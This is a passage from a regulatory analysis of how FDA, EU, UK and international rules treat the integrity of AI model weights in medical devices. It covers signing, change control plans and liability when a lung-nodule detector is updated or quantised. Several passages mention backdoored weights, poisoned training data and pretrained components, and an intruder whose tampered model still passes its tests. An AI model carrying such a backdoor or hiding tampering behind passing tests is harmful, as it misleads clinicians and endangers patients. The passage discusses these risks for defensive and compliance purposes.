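FDA also warns against relying on cyclic redundancy checks, short codes that detect accidental damage but not deliberate tampering.

The guidance never mentions model weights, but its general terms are broad enough to cover them. It mentions AI once, to say that its security objectives apply to devices that contain AI. It defines integrity as a property of "data, information and software" and quotes a definition of software that includes data stored in hardware. A manufacturer that signed its program but not the weights would find it hard to argue that it had followed these recommendations.

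Two passages in the guidance fit models less well. The first describes a security patch as a change to "device code". If a manufacturer discovers a backdoor in its model's weights, the remedy is a new weights file, and the code may stay the same. Treating the new file as a patch would be sensible, but the guidance leaves unclear whether it counts as one.

The second lists changes that are unlikely to affect cybersecurity and need less documentation, such as a change to an algorithm that does not alter the software's architecture, structure or connections. New weights seem to fit this description. Less documentation is reasonable if the detector still checks updates in the same way, but the new weights themselves could contain a backdoor.

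The bill of materials has a similar gap. FDA wants a machine-readable list covering purchased and open-source components, with the level of support for each and the date support ends, and recommends giving the list to users. FDA doesn't say whether a pretrained model counts as a component, so a manufacturer could list every software library and leave out the model the research team started from. Bills of materials designed for machine learning do include models.

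### FDA's guidance on AI

FDA's separate guidance on AI in medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is a draft marked "Not for implementation". According to the National Law Review's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025), the draft supplements FDA's general cybersecurity guidance. It discusses threats such as poisoned training data.

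FDA still listed the document as a draft in July 2026. It had put the final version on the "B-list", the lower-priority part of its guidance plans for the 2026 fiscal year. In April 2026 the head of FDA's device centre said the centre planned to issue the final version, MedTech Dive reported. Until it does, manufacturers can treat the draft as a sign of what FDA may ask for, but not as its settled view.

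FDA is at an earlier stage with generative AI. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on 18 August and asked for comments. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that the paper sets no policy. The discussion paper does raise an integrity problem, because a manufacturer may need to monitor both its own product and the underlying foundation model, which another company may control. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

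### Planned and unplanned changes

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for a significant change to a device. Section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets it get permission for certain changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the changes and how the manufacturer will assess them, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The manufacturer can then release changes consistent with the authorised plan without another submission.

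FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final, unlike the draft on AI devices. RAPS (2024) reports that an earlier final version, from December 2024, added a section on version control.

Suppose the plan for the lung-nodule detector allows the manufacturer to retrain it for new types of CT scanner. Each new version must find at least 90% of the nodules in a fixed test set and draw no more than two false boxes per scan. The outcome then depends on who makes a change as well as on the test results:

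| Change | Manufacturer's signature | Covered by the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer retrains the model, which finds 92% with 1.5 false boxes per scan | Valid | Yes |
| The manufacturer retrains it, but it finds only 88% | Valid | No |
| The manufacturer adds detection of a second disease | Valid | No |
| An intruder edits the weights, and the model still passes both tests | Invalid | No |
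| A hospital retrains its own copy, which finds 93% | Invalid | No |

In the second and third rows, the manufacturer may have signed a release that FDA has not authorised. In the fourth row, good test results don't make the intruder's version legitimate. A hospital could therefore ask the manufacturer to include a signed statement with each update, giving the test results and the authorisation or plan that covers the update. The statement could still be false despite the signature.

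### The European Union

In the EU, Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation contains the binding security requirements. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. They must protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop the devices from working as intended. They must also specify the minimum hardware, network characteristics and security measures that the software needs. The annex doesn't mention model weights or signatures.

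The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national authorities, explains these duties in its cybersecurity guidance, MDCG 2019-16. The guidance is not binding and has no section on trained models.

The AI Act is more specific. The lung-nodule detector would be a high-risk system, because it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess before sale. Article 15 requires such systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance.

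Where appropriate, the manufacturer has to take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality. A manufacturer that starts from a pretrained model therefore has to address the risk of tampering with that model. Article 15 doesn't require signing, because it leaves the choice of measures open.

These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk uses, such as recruitment.

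The rules could change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 15 would not apply to them directly. Manufacturers should check the outcome before they plan around the 2028 date. The security duties in the Medical Device Regulation already apply.

### The United Kingdom

The safety requirements in Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 come from a 1993 EU directive. They require manufacturers to validate software and manage its risks but, unlike the newer EU regulation, don't mention unauthorised access. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

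The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, has been working on reforms for several years. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British regulators are still developing frameworks better suited to generative AI.

In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which applies to AI in general. It recommends that developers release hashes of the model components they share, so that recipients can verify the components. This recommendation is more specific than anything in the device rules.

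### An international standard and joint government advice

IEC 81001-5-1 is an international standard for the security of health software from development to retirement. It requires manufacturers to provide a way to check the integrity of released files and to protect their private signing keys. FDA names it as a possible framework for secure development and says it may meet part of the testing recommendations. The standard covers a manufacturer's working methods, so following it doesn't prove that a particular package is genuine.

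Parts of the hospital's receiving procedure draw on *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, joint guidance from agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The guidance is for organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else. It recommends using digital signatures and checksums to confirm the origin and integrity of model files, and running a full evaluation before switching to a new version of a model. It is voluntary, but it covers some of what a hospital should check, which the device rules barely address.

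### Who is responsible for a changed model?

The answer depends mainly on who made the change and who first put the model to medical use:

| Case | Who is probably responsible | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A manufacturer sends a signed update | The manufacturer for the update, the hospital for how it installs and uses it | Whether the regulator's authorisation covers the change |
| A hospital quantises an approved model | The hospital for the change and its effects | Whether the change makes the hospital a manufacturer |
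| A hospital installs an open model | The hospital, unless the publisher offers it as a medical device | Whether installing the model counts as making a device |

For a signed update in the United States, the manufacturer needs either a plan that covers the change or, if the change is significant, a new submission. Similarly, under the AI Act, a change that the manufacturer planned and documented in the original assessment doesn't count as a "substantial modification".

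Section 524B doesn't require the hospital to verify the update. FDA calls cybersecurity a shared responsibility, but its guidance can't bind a hospital. The guidance recommends that the device itself reject updates that fail authentication, which protects hospitals that don't check updates themselves. Under the AI Act, hospitals will have to use high-risk systems according to the instructions. If the instructions include verifying each signature, a hospital that skips the check could then be breaking the law.

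Suppose the hospital's graphics card has too little memory for the approved detector, so IT staff quantise the model, compressing its weights to eight bits. The manufacturer has neither tested nor signed the new file.

Section 524B doesn't fit this case well because its definition of a cyber device refers to software that the *applicant* validated, installed or authorised, and the hospital is not an applicant. However, FDA's quality rules use the term *remanufacturer* for anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use. The rules don't define "significantly" as a fixed percentage. Rane's tests showed that compression can change many of a model's decisions while hardly affecting its accuracy, so a regulator could consider the change significant because of those decisions even if the hospital cited the accuracy to argue that it was minor.

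The EU's threshold seems lower. Under Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation, anyone who modifies a device in a way that *may* affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital that compresses the model because its hardware is too small is probably also ignoring the manufacturer's minimum hardware requirements. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification could likewise make the hospital the system's legal provider.

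In England, a separate NHS standard, DCB0160, requires organisations to manage the clinical risks of the health IT they deploy. A hospital there would have to assess the compressed model's risks even if the hospital did not count as a manufacturer.

Correcting the detector's coordinate setting is different if the manufacturer's instructions allow it. The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the settings users can change and identify those that could increase security risks. If the instructions don't mention quantisation, the safest course is to ask the manufacturer for a tested and signed eight-bit version. The manufacturer would then be responsible for the conversion, as it is for any other update.

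**An open model.** Whether the model is a medical device in the United States depends partly on what it analyses. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* summarises FDA's guidance of January 2026 on software that supports clinical decisions. Such software falls outside the device rules only if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns.
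- It uses ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and discharge summaries.
- It offers options to a clinician without issuing commands.
- It explains its basis well enough for the clinician to review it.

An open lung-nodule detector fails the first condition, so it would be a device if the hospital used it for diagnosis. An open language model that suggests treatment options from a discharge summary might meet all four conditions if it explains its suggestions adequately. If the same model were used to interpret a CT scan, it would fail the first condition too. The weights could be identical in both uses, so a hash of them can't show which rules apply.

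A publisher that offers the detector only for research may never make a submission to FDA. In that case, Section 524B requires no security plan, patches or bill of materials from anyone. American rules exempt licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice. The exemption refers to practitioners such as physicians, so it is unclear whether it covers a hospital that installs a model for all its radiologists.

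The EU has an exemption for devices that a hospital makes and uses itself. The hospital must meet the relevant safety requirements, document the device and have a suitable quality management system. It must also explain why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. That would be difficult for lung-nodule detection if suitable commercial products are available. It is also unclear whether downloading a finished model counts as making a device.

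Under the AI Act, a device counts as high-risk if the medical device rules require an outside body to assess it, but in-house devices don't go through that assessment. On a literal reading, a hospital's own detector might therefore not have to meet Article 15, even though an identical commercial one would.

In Great Britain, the device regulations mainly concern products placed on the market, so software that a hospital adapts only for its own patients may fall outside them. DCB0160 would still apply in England.

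If a hospital installs an open model, there may also be no one legally required to warn it about security flaws. Its own staff would have to follow advisories for software such as MONAI, decide whether each flaw affects the hospital, and test every fix before using the model on patients again.
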